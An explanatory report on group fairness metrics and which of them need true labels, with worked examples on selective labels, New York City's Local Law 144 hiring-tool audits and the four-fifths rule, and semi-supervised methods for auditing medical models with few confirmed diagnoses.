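# Group fairness metrics that need true labels, and how to evaluate them when outcomes are unobserved

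## The fairness metrics and which of them need true labels

Group fairness metrics are statistics for checking whether a decision procedure treats groups of people alike. Auditors apply them to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bank grants a loan, a judge detains a defendant before trial, or a health plan phones a patient about extra care. The groups are usually defined by characteristics that anti-discrimination law protects, such as race or sex. The calculation is the same whether a person, a statistical model or both made the decision.

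Much of the current literature grew out of a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The company behind the score answered that a high-risk rating meant the same thing in both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants rated high-risk did reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides had calculated correctly but were using different metrics.

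Both sides also needed to know who had reoffended. Whether someone reoffended is an example of a true label, which is the fact about a person that a decision should track, coded 1 or 0. Other examples are "would repay" and "needs help". *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2026) sorts group metrics into those that use only the decisions and those that also use actual outcomes. Decisions are nearly always on file but actual outcomes often aren't, and how much an auditor can learn without them depends on the metric.

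### The two-by-two table

Set the decision against the true label, and each person lands in one of four cells.

| | True label 1 | True label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision: yes | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Decision: no | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

"Positive" does not mean "good" here. When a court decides whom to detain, the "yes" decision is detention and a true label of 1 means that the defendant would commit a crime if released, so a false positive is a defendant who is detained but would not have committed a crime if released.

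An auditor draws up one such table per group and takes five shares from it:

- The base rate, (TP + FN) / everyone, is the share of the group whose true label is 1.
- The selection rate, (TP + FP) / everyone, is the share of the group that receives a yes.
- The true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share who receive a yes among people whose true label is 1. Some authors report its complement, the false negative rate.
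- The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share who receive a yes among people whose true label is 0.
- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of yes decisions that went to people whose true label is 1. Statisticians also call it the positive predictive value.

This section uses one invented example for all the metrics. A city welfare office contacts people it thinks need help. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and the office contacts 300 from each.

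| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In need, contacted (TP) | 240 | 160 |
| In need, not contacted (FN) | 160 | 40 |
| Not in need, contacted (FP) | 60 | 140 |
| Not in need, not contacted (TN) | 540 | 660 |
| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.53 |

### The metrics

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, independence or group fairness, holds when the same share of each group receives a yes. The office meets it exactly, with a selection rate of 0.30 in both groups. The disparate impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the other's, which here is 1. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) gives 0.8 as the usual pass mark, a figure borrowed from US employment guidelines.

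Equal opportunity holds when true positive rates are equal across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced it with lending in mind, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The office fails this test because it misses 40% of the people in need in group A and 20% of those in group B.

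Predictive equality holds when the false positive rates are equal across groups. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) applies it to bail, where it means that among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released, courts detain the same share of each racial group. The office's false positive rates are 0.10 and 0.175, so predictive equality fails here too, though a false positive in this case leads to a wasted phone call rather than detention.

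Equalised odds, also from Hardt and colleagues, requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. There are at least two ways to summarise it in one number. According to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, that Python library takes the larger of the two gaps, which here is 0.20. Average odds is the mean of the two signed gaps. For A minus B, that is half of (−0.075 − 0.20), or about −0.14. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Kadıoğlu and Michalský, 2024) treats average odds between −0.2 and 0.2 as acceptable, so the office would pass despite missing needy people in A at twice the rate in B. A worse weakness of average odds is that gaps of opposite sign cancel. A true positive gap of −0.2 and a false positive gap of +0.2 average to zero, even though a procedure with both gaps is far from satisfying equalised odds.

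Predictive parity, which is easily confused with predictive equality, means equal precision across groups. The company behind COMPAS used this metric to defend its tool. In the example, 80% of contacts in group A reach someone in need, compared with 53% in group B.

Which gap between groups matters most depends on how a positive decision affects the person. When the decision brings help, the people who lose out are those who needed it and were missed, so the true positive rate is the natural metric to compare. When it brings detention or a fraud inspection, false positives matter more. The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* adds that comparing selection rates treats the decision itself as the benefit or burden, while comparing error rates treats only wrong decisions as harmful.

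### Which metrics need labels

Kadıoğlu and Michalský tabulated six common metrics by whether they require true labels, and listed only demographic parity and the disparate impact ratio as not requiring them. Predictive parity, which they left out, is an in-between case.

| Metric | What has to match across groups | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | None |
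| Disparate impact ratio | Selection rate, compared as a ratio | None |
| Predictive parity | Precision | For people who received a yes |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | For people on both sides of the decision |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | For people on both sides of the decision |
| Equalised odds | True and false positive rates | For people on both sides of the decision |
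| Average odds | Mean of the two gaps is zero | For people on both sides of the decision |

In the two-by-two table of decisions and true outcomes, precision uses only the top row, the people who received a yes. Each error rate is calculated down a column, which includes a cell from the bottom row, so it also needs true outcomes for people who received a no. Hardt and colleagues state that checking their criteria requires the joint distribution of decision, group and true outcome. They assume that the auditor has it, which is reasonable in a paper defining the criteria but less so in an actual audit.

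Demographic parity does not need true labels, though people often mistakenly think it does. Software may be part of the reason. Fairlearn's function for the demographic parity gap takes the true labels as its first input but does not use them. In the code that accompanies *Group Fairness Metrics*, a comment beside that input reads "is ignored". Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) exclude demographic parity from their study of missing labels, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, because it can be estimated directly.

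Judging whether a gap in selection rates is justified, however, requires labels. Suppose the office contacted 40% of group A and 20% of group B. An auditor without labels would see a ratio of 0.5 and might suspect neglect of group B, while one with labels would see that the contact rates match the rates of need. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity as a criterion because even a perfectly accurate decision violates it when base rates differ. They add that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other.

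US employment law has the same two-step structure. A selection procedure with a disparate impact is unlawful unless the employer shows that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", and even then it is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer equally well with less discriminatory effect. Selection rates establish the impact, but the defence and the search for an alternative both depend on how well the procedure picks people who can do the job. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) warns that accuracy figures from observed outcomes alone can give the wrong answer about whether such an alternative exists. But for some existing rules, it shows how to construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no worse on demographic parity, whatever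 values the missing labels take.

Conditional demographic parity partly avoids the problem. It compares selection rates only among people who share some factor that the auditor accepts as legitimate, such as the number of prior convictions, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues use. The standard illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Men had the higher acceptance rate overall, but women tended to apply to more competitive departments. Fairlearn recounts that when the 85 departments were examined separately, only four showed a bias against women and six showed one against men. This comparison required no true labels. But someone has to decide which factors are legitimate, and if the argument for using prior convictions is that they predict reoffending, testing it requires data on who reoffended.

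### Why the metrics conflict when base rates differ

One identity, which follows directly from the two-by-two table, accounts for most of the trouble:

selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates, their selection rates must differ, unless the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, which means that decisions are unrelated to need. So when base rates differ, no procedure whose decisions are related to need can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds. Better targeting would not let the office satisfy both. With 300 contacts per group, perfect targeting would reach 300 of the 400 people in need in A, a true positive rate of 0.75, and all 200 in B, a true positive rate of 1.

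When base rates differ between groups, neither equalised odds nor demographic parity implies the other. The description of equalised odds in Fairlearn's guide as "stricter than demographic parity" is therefore correct only when base rates are equal.

Predictive parity runs into a similar obstacle. Chouldechova derives the relation

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

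where p is the base rate. Hold precision and the true positive rate equal across two groups, and the false positive rates have to differ in proportion to p / (1 − p). In the Broward County data behind the COMPAS dispute, the rate of recorded reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. A score with equal precision and equal true positive rates would therefore have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. A good part of what ProPublica found was bound to appear in any imperfect score that the company could defend on grounds of precision. Chouldechova does not treat this as an acquittal. She goes on to show how unequal error rates translate into heavier penalties for one group, and she describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

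### The same office without the missing labels

Now suppose the office learns whether someone is in need only by contacting them. This is called selective labels, where the record contains labels only for people who received a particular decision. The office then knows only the top row of each group's two-by-two table, which is 240 and 60 for group A and 160 and 140 for group B. It also knows that it did not contact the other 700 people in each group.

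Precision is still 0.80 for group A and 0.53 for group B, but the true positive rates can no longer be calculated because nobody knows how many people the office missed. If it missed u people in group A, that group's true positive rate is 240 / (240 + u). Since u could be anything from 0 to 700, the rate could be as high as 1 or as low as 0.26. For B, 160 / (160 + u) ranges from 1 down to 0.19. These limits are called bounds, the lowest and highest values of a metric that are consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Here the auditor has made no assumptions. A's rate minus B's is really −0.20, but it could lie anywhere between −0.74 and +0.81, so the data do not show which group is worse off.

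The bounds on the false positive rate are also wide, at 0.08 to 1 for A and 0.17 to 1 for B. The more of the 700 who are in need, the lower the true positive rate and the higher the false positive rate. An auditor who treats the two sets of bounds as independent will therefore consider combinations that no value of u could produce.

More data of the same sort would not narrow the bounds. They would be identical with a million people per group and the same proportions. Econometricians call a quantity identified when enough data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states that disparities that condition on the true outcome are not identified under selective labels without further assumptions.

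An auditor who drops the uncontacted people and uses only the complete records will find no gap in true positive rates in this example. Everyone left in the data was contacted, so the rate is 1 for both groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show formally that the equal opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero, whatever the gap in the whole population.

Alternatively, the auditor might assume that uncontacted people are in need as often as contacted ones. The estimated number of missed cases is then 560 in A and about 373 in B, and the estimated true positive rate is 0.30 in both groups, although the true rates are 0.60 and 0.80. Under this assumption, the share of people in need who got a call equals the share of all people who got one, so the auditor is testing demographic parity rather than equal opportunity.

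What would help is one outside number per group. Rearranging an identity that Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, use to compare the metrics gives

true positive rate = precision × selection rate / base rate

The office already knows the first two terms. If a household survey put the rates of need at 0.40 and 0.20, the formula would give true positive rates of 0.60 and 0.80, and the office wouldn't have to find out which uncontacted people were in need. Even a rough survey would help. If it put A's base rate between 0.35 and 0.45, A's true positive rate would be between 0.53 and 0.69.

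Without a survey, the auditor has to rely on assumptions. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) expresses these as a limit on how much the chance of a true label of 1 may differ between people with and without an observed outcome who share the same recorded characteristics. A limit of zero means the chance is the same for both, while having no limit gives the worst-case bounds again. Most defensible assumptions fall between these two. If the auditor can argue that uncontacted people are at most half as likely to be in need as contacted ones, which is plausible if the office has any skill in choosing whom to contact, the lower bound on the true positive rate rises to 0.46 in both groups. The upper bound stays at 1, so the direction of the gap is still unknown.

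Precision could still be computed exactly only because the decision being audited also determined whose labels were observed. If the office wanted to vet a new model before using it, the model would pick some people the office had never contacted. Their labels would be missing, so precision could only be bounded as well.

### Potential outcomes

In the example, need is a fact that a phone call can establish, but many true labels are more hypothetical. Whether an applicant "would repay" is a claim about what would happen if the bank made the loan, and for a refused applicant the bank never makes it. Statisticians handle such claims with potential outcomes. Each person has one outcome that would follow a yes and another that would follow a no. The decision brings about one of them, and the other is never observed. Textbook examples tend to ignore this problem. Garg and colleagues illustrate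 their metrics with 100 loan applicants and state how many would repay "if all the members of both groups were given loans", which a lender that refuses some applicants cannot observe.

Defining a true label therefore requires specifying which potential outcome it refers to. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish two common cases. A lender or bail judge decides whether to grant an opportunity, so the relevant outcome is what would happen if the person received it. A child-welfare agency or tutoring scheme decides whether to intervene to prevent harm, so the relevant outcome is what would happen without the intervention. In marketing and job training, the label can depend on both outcomes, because the aim is to find responders, people who would have the good outcome if contacted or treated but not otherwise.

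### How a label comes to be missing

The mildest case is that too few true labels were collected. A hospital could in principle confirm every patient's diagnosis, but because confirmation costs money, it has confirmed only a few hundred among many thousands of records. If chance alone determined which records were confirmed, the error rates are still identified, but the auditor's estimates of them are noisy. Bhatti and colleagues give the standard name for such labels, missing completely at random.

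With selective labels, a past decision determines which outcomes are observed. If that decision depended only on characteristics recorded in the data, the labels are "missing at random", although the pattern may not look random. People with the same recorded characteristics are then comparable whether or not their labels are known. If a judge also reacted to something in the courtroom that was not recorded, and it bears on reoffending, the labels are "missing not at random", and the known outcomes of people with similar records can't stand in for the missing ones. Bhatti and colleagues found in experiments on three standard datasets that the way values went missing made little difference to fairness metrics, but they removed values only from the input variables, so their result doesn't show that the same holds for missing labels.

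Sometimes every record has a label, but the label is a proxy for the outcome of interest. Courts record arrests rather than offences, for example, and insurers record spending rather than illness. Guerdan and colleagues call the resulting discrepancy outcome measurement error. An auditor can compute every metric from a proxy without any warning from the software, but the true positive rates will be for arrest or spending. A dataset can also have both proxy and selective labels, as when a bail dataset records rearrest, which is a proxy, and only for defendants whom a judge released.

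The decision can also change the recorded outcome. Suppose an agency visits a high-risk family and the visit prevents harm. A naive audit sees that no harm occurred and counts the visit as a false positive. The label should be the potential outcome without the visit, but the file records the outcome with it. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and others in which models trained on such records systematically underestimated risk for the high-risk people who would have benefited most from the intervention.

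The responder label is the hardest case because it depends on what the same person would do both with and without contact. Kadıoğlu and Michalský point out that a company cannot both enrol a customer in a campaign and leave them out. Collecting more labels does not help, because this one cannot be observed for any customer, contacted or not. A randomised experiment can show how much contact raises purchases on average in each group, but not which buyers would have bought anyway.

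## Hiring tools audited on selection rates alone

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which took effect on 5 July 2023, requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias. The required audit uses no true labels. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public, and candidates or employees receive notice.

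In hiring, the true label is whether an applicant would do the job well, which no employer knows for everyone who applied. The city's audit compares selection rates instead, so it tests demographic parity.

### What the audit must calculate

The law covers any computational process whose "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*). Under the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, a tool meets that standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview can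 therefore avoid the audit.

For a tool that gives a yes or a no, the auditor calculates the share of each group that moves forward, then divides it by the share for the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If 60% of men and 45% of women get an interview, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The auditor repeats this for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two.

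DCWP illustrates the method with a CV screener that selects 48% of men and 47% of women, a ratio of 0.98. The lowest ratio for any racial category is 0.84, for Black applicants. Among the categories that combine race and sex, Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.79. The tool selected seven of the 17 applicants in this category, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may omit the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but the published summary must justify the omission and still give the category's size and selection rate.

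When a tool gives only a score, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scores above it, which the rule calls the scoring rate. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. In DCWP's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Hispanic men have the highest scoring rate, 75%, and Asian women have a rate of 25%, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33.

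An employer's real cut-off may be far from the median. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups and half of each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them come from one group, the selection rates are 15% and 5%. The impact ratio at the employer's cut-off is then 0.33, but an audit based on the median would still report 1.

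By default, the rule also requires the auditor to use historical data from actual use of the tool, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on other employers' data only if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. The auditor may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and the summary must explain how the test data were obtained. Pooling employers' data gives the auditor a larger sample, but opposite disparities at two employers can cancel out.

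The rule sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.33 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though other discrimination laws still apply.

### The four-fifths rule

DCWP took its calculation from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines do set a threshold. Federal enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The tool that selected 60% of men and 45% of women falls below this threshold, with a ratio of 0.75.

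This is a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies. They can treat a smaller gap as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and they can discount a larger one if it is based on a small number of people, such as the 17 women in DCWP's example.

A ratio below 0.80 is evidence only for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. It does not establish that an employer broke the law, because the employer can still defend the procedure as job-related.

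Under the Guidelines, employers defend their selection procedures with validity studies, and EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)* covers three kinds. A criterion-related study checks whether scores go with measured job performance, so missing labels are a problem for it. A content study doesn't need those labels because it shows that the test is a sample of the work, such as a typing test for typists. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait the job depends on. Local Law 144 requires none of these studies. Yet Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

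The federal rule may not last much longer. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. In the office's view, disparate-impact liability reaches only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). On that view, a ratio of 0.75 would be weak evidence of liability on its own. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency planned to act in November 2026, with effect from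 January 2027, but no final rule had appeared by early December.

The legal opinion does not bind the courts, and the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act remain in force. The city's calculation does not depend on the Guidelines, because DCWP wrote the formula into its own rule. But DCWP took its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a federal reporting form that EEOC (2026) has proposed to stop requiring employers to file.

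### Why the audit does without labels

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, the tool passes 300 of them to interview, and the employer hires 20. Some months later, the employer will have performance reviews for those 20. The other 980 applicants, including 280 whom the tool approved, will have no label.

The welfare office in the previous section was in a better position, because it learned the true label of everyone it contacted and could at least calculate precision. The employer cannot calculate even that, because interviewers chose the 20 hires and there is no reason to think they resemble the other 280. Pooling data from several employers would add hires, but a good review at one company may not mean the same as a good review at another. Selection rates, however, are available as soon as the tool has been used.

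### How a tool can pass or fail for the wrong reason

Two hypothetical tools, a CV screener and a skills test, each assess 800 applicants from group A and 800 from group B. Both tools produce the same results for group A. "Qualified" applicants are those who would do the job well, though a real auditor would not know who they are.

| | Group A, either tool | Group B, CV screener | Group B, skills test |
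|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, passed | 450 | 360 | 315 |
| Qualified, rejected | 50 | 140 | 35 |
| Not qualified, passed | 30 | 120 | 45 |
| Not qualified, rejected | 270 | 180 | 405 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The CV screener has a perfect impact ratio, yet it rejects 28% of qualified people in group B and 10% of those in group A. The selection rates are still equal because it passes more unqualified people from group B. A screener could behave like this if its developers had trained it mostly on CVs from group A and it did little better than chance on CVs from group B.

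The skills test fails the four-fifths rule but satisfies equalised odds exactly. In both groups, a qualified applicant has a 90% chance of passing and an unqualified applicant has a 10% chance. The selection rates differ only because 500 of the 800 applicants in group A are qualified, compared with 350 in group B.

What an auditor can infer from a low selection-rate ratio therefore depends on who applied. If the same share of each group is qualified, a tool with equal true and false positive rates must also have equal selection rates. An auditor who can defend that assumption can conclude from a ratio of 0.75 that the error rates differ. But even under that assumption, a ratio of 1 doesn't show that the error rates are equal. The CV screener had a ratio of 1 and equally qualified applicants in both groups, but its error rates differed.

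The assumption is hard to defend in hiring because employers influence who applies. Suppose the employer using the skills test advertises more widely and attracts another 200 applicants from group B, none of them qualified. With a false positive rate of 10%, the test passes 20 of them. Group B's selection rate falls to 38% and its impact ratio to 0.63, although the test's error rates have not changed. An employer that cared only about the ratio would therefore have a reason to advertise less widely.

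The employer could also adjust the results. Passing another 24 people from group B would raise the skills test's selection-rate ratio to 0.80. If the employer picked them at random from the 440 it had rejected, about two would be qualified. Hardt and colleagues made the same objection to demographic parity in lending. In hiring, interviewers could also turn all 24 away, and an audit of the screening stage would not record it.

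### The case for selection rates

The best argument for leaving labels out is that the labels available in hiring may be biased. Performance reviews are supervisors' opinions, and a supervisor who underrates one group produces labels that are systematically too low for that group.

Suppose that 500 people in group B could do the job well, the same number as in group A, but supervisors would recognise only 350 of them. Even if the employer had a supervisor's rating for every applicant, an audit against those ratings would produce the figures in the table. The true positive rate would be 0.90 in both groups, and the skills test would be cleared. But 150 qualified people are now in the "not qualified" rows. If the test passes 10% of them, like everyone else in those rows, it passes 330 of the 500 qualified people in group B. The real true positive rate for group B is then 0.66, against 0.90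 for group A. The audit against ratings would have missed this problem, while the impact ratio of 0.75 would have been a correct warning.

The applicant data cannot show which account of the skills test is correct. That depends on whether the supervisors' ratings are fair, which requires a separate investigation.

Selection rates are also hard to dispute. Two auditors with the same records will get the same answer, and neither has to decide what good performance means. The main gap in the records is that some applicants do not state their sex or race. In DCWP's CV example, the auditor left out 250 such people, about 9% of the total. Whatever their sex and results, the ratio for women could not have been lower than about 0.81. This leaves far less uncertainty than the worst-case bounds on the welfare office's true positive rates, though for a small racial group, 250 unknown applicants could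 change the ratio drastically.

The impact ratio is useful as a warning that a tool needs a closer look, but it is much weaker evidence that the tool is fair. An employer that publishes a ratio near 1 may reassure applicants more than the figure justifies. A content study would be a sensible addition to the city's audit because it checks whether the tool measures the work and needs no performance data from rejected applicants.

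### Compliance and enforcement

The public can check selection rates only if employers publish them, and the city has been poor at ensuring they do. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of DCWP's enforcement in December 2025. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective".

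RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where DCWP had found one. These figures concern whether employers followed the law's procedures, so they don't show how many tools unfairly reject qualified people.

According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The definition of a covered tool makes this harder, because a company with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool does not carry enough weight to count.

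DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a more aggressive agency under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 25 (New York City Council, 2026), the city has also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. The Council does not appear to have amended Local Law 144 itself, so as of late 2026 an employer still has to publish selection rates and impact ratios but does not have to show that its tool picks people who can do the job.

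## Medical models with few confirmed diagnoses

Hospitals can usually find out whether a patient had a disease, unlike employers, who never learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job. But a clinician has to read the chart, which takes time. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, report that labelling a medical image takes 2 to 15 minutes. A discharge summary, the written account of a hospital stay, can take 10 minutes and often needs several experienced clinicians to agree. Hospitals therefore confirm few diagnoses, and even when those patients are chosen at random, estimates of a model's error rates can be too noisy to use.

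### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a model flags patients for possible depression. In each of two groups, 5% of patients have it, and a clinician reads 1,000 randomly chosen charts per group. The true positive rate is calculated only from patients who have depression, about 50 in each sample. If the rate is 0.6 in both groups, the standard error of each estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.07. The standard error of the gap between the groups is about 0.10, so a 95% interval extends about 0.19 either side of the estimated gap.

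An audit this size could easily miss a gap of 0.15 or get the direction of a gap wrong. If the model detects 65% of cases in the first group and 55% in the second, about 15% of such audits would show a higher detection rate in the second group.

False positive rates are much easier to estimate for a rare disease, because 950 of the 1,000 patients are healthy. With a false positive rate of 0.1, the margin of error on the gap between groups is about 0.03. The hospital would need about 14,750 labelled charts per group to reduce the margin on the gap in true positive rates to 0.05. At 10 minutes a chart, labelling both groups would take a clinician nearly 5,000 hours.

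In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) give an even more demanding example. The smaller group makes up 20% of the data, 20% of each group have a true label of 1, and the groups' true positive rates are 95% and 90%. An auditor needs at least 96,000 labels to have a 95% chance of estimating that five-point gap to within one point. When Ji et al. drew samples of 50 to 200 labels from real datasets, many of the estimated gaps were two or three times too large, and a fair number had the wrong sign.

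### How unlabelled records help

Unlabelled records contain no diagnoses, but they do show how many patients in each group received each score from the model. The labelled sample shows how often patients with a given score are ill. An auditor can combine the two, one group at a time:

1. Fit a model of the diagnosis to the labelled patients, using the score and any other useful information on file, such as age.
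2. Use it to give every unlabelled patient a probability of being ill, which serves as an imputed label, a prediction standing in for the missing one.
3. Compare the predictions with the actual diagnoses in the labelled sample, and correct them if they are too high or too low on average.
4. Add up the probabilities for the flagged patients and divide by the total for all patients. This gives the estimated true positive rate. The interval around it depends on how far the predictions missed the actual diagnoses.

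This invented example covers one group and uses three score bands instead of a fitted curve. The model flags only patients in the high band.

| Score band | Labelled patients | Of whom ill | Unlabelled patients | Estimated ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 70 | 35 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Middle | 140 | 14 | 14,000 | 1,400 |
| Low | 790 | 6 | 80,000 | 608 |
| Total | 1,000 | 55 | 100,000 | 5,008 |

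The estimated true positive rate is 35 / 55, or 0.64, using the labelled patients alone. But by chance, 7% of these patients are high scorers, compared with 6% of the unlabelled patients. Using the full records corrects this imbalance and lowers the estimate to 3,000 / 5,008, or 0.60.

The unlabelled records cannot remove all the error, because the illness rate in each band still comes from the labelled sample. The figure of 608 missed cases in the low band is based on six people. If the clinician had happened to find nine, the estimated true positive rate would have been 0.56. In this example, using the unlabelled records cuts the variance by about 24% on average, which narrows the margin of error on the gap between two such groups from 0.19 to 0.17.

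With bands, the correction in step 3 happens automatically, because the predicted and actual numbers of ill labelled patients match in every band. With a smooth curve, they may not match. Suppose the curve predicts that 4.5% of unlabelled patients and 4.6% of labelled patients are ill, but 5.5% of the labelled patients actually are. The auditor adds the missing 0.9 points to the 4.5% and estimates a base rate of 5.4%. The auditor then corrects the share of patients who are both flagged and ill in the same way, and divides the result by the base rate. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

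### The Gao and Gronsbell method

Gao and Gronsbell build the correction into the fitting instead. Their method, Infairness, fits a separate logistic regression for each group, using a flexible curve for the score. The regression can include patient information that the original model did not use, and it also includes that model's yes-or-no decision as an input. Including the decision makes the predicted number of ill patients match the actual number, both among labelled patients the model flagged and among those it did not, apart from a small adjustment that vanishes in large samples.

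As a result, the estimated gap converges to the true one as the labelled sample grows, even if the regression curve has the wrong shape. Lower variance is guaranteed only if the regression is correct. In simulations with imperfect regressions, the method still generally did better than using the labelled patients alone.

The main assumption is that the hospital chose patients for labelling at random, either from everyone or within each group. There must also be far more unlabelled than labelled patients, and the original model must have been trained on other data. Each group needs enough labels too. In a simulation with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, though the other methods did no better.

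Gao and Gronsbell tested Infairness on records from a Boston hospital's critical care units, comparing white with non-white patients. They had confirmed depression labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, Infairness cut the variance of the estimated gaps in true and false positive rates by at least 43.5%, which is equivalent to achieving the same precision with 43.5% fewer labels. A cut of that size makes a confidence interval only about 25% narrower, because the interval's width depends on the square root of the variance. A margin of 0.19 would become 0.14. They found no statistically significant gap in either rate, but with fewer than 900 labels this is weak evidence that the model is fair.

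Their other audit covered a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Radiologists had labelled images from 500 patients, and another 64,740 patients had no label. The method cut the variance of the estimated gap in true positive rates between women and men by 60.9%, and the narrower interval suggested a possible violation of equal opportunity. For the gap in false positive rates, the efficiency ratio of 1.97 implies a cut of about 49%, not the 56.3% given in the paper.

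Savings like these depend on how well the score and other information predict the disease. If the score is useless, the method cuts the variance of the true positive rate by a proportion equal to the base rate, which is 30% for a condition that affects 30% of patients and 5% for one that affects 5%.

An auditor can also need fewer labels by choosing how many charts to take from each band. In the three-band example, taking about 150 charts from the high band, 320 from the middle and 530 from the low would cut the variance by about 49% instead of 24%. Unequal sampling doesn't bias the estimate here, because the auditor calculates the illness rate separately within each band.

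### The earlier Bayesian method

Ji and colleagues had already used unlabelled records in 2020. Their method relies on calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 are ill. Many models' scores are not, so the method learns a correction for each group from the labelled sample:

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + exp(−c − a log s + b log(1 − s)))

Here, s is the original score, and a, b and c are numbers estimated for each group. If a and b are 1 and c is 0, the score is unchanged. A shared prior distribution links the groups' values, so the estimates for a group with few labels also use information from the other groups. The method then draws 800 plausible sets of values and calculates the fairness gap for each, which gives a best estimate and a range.

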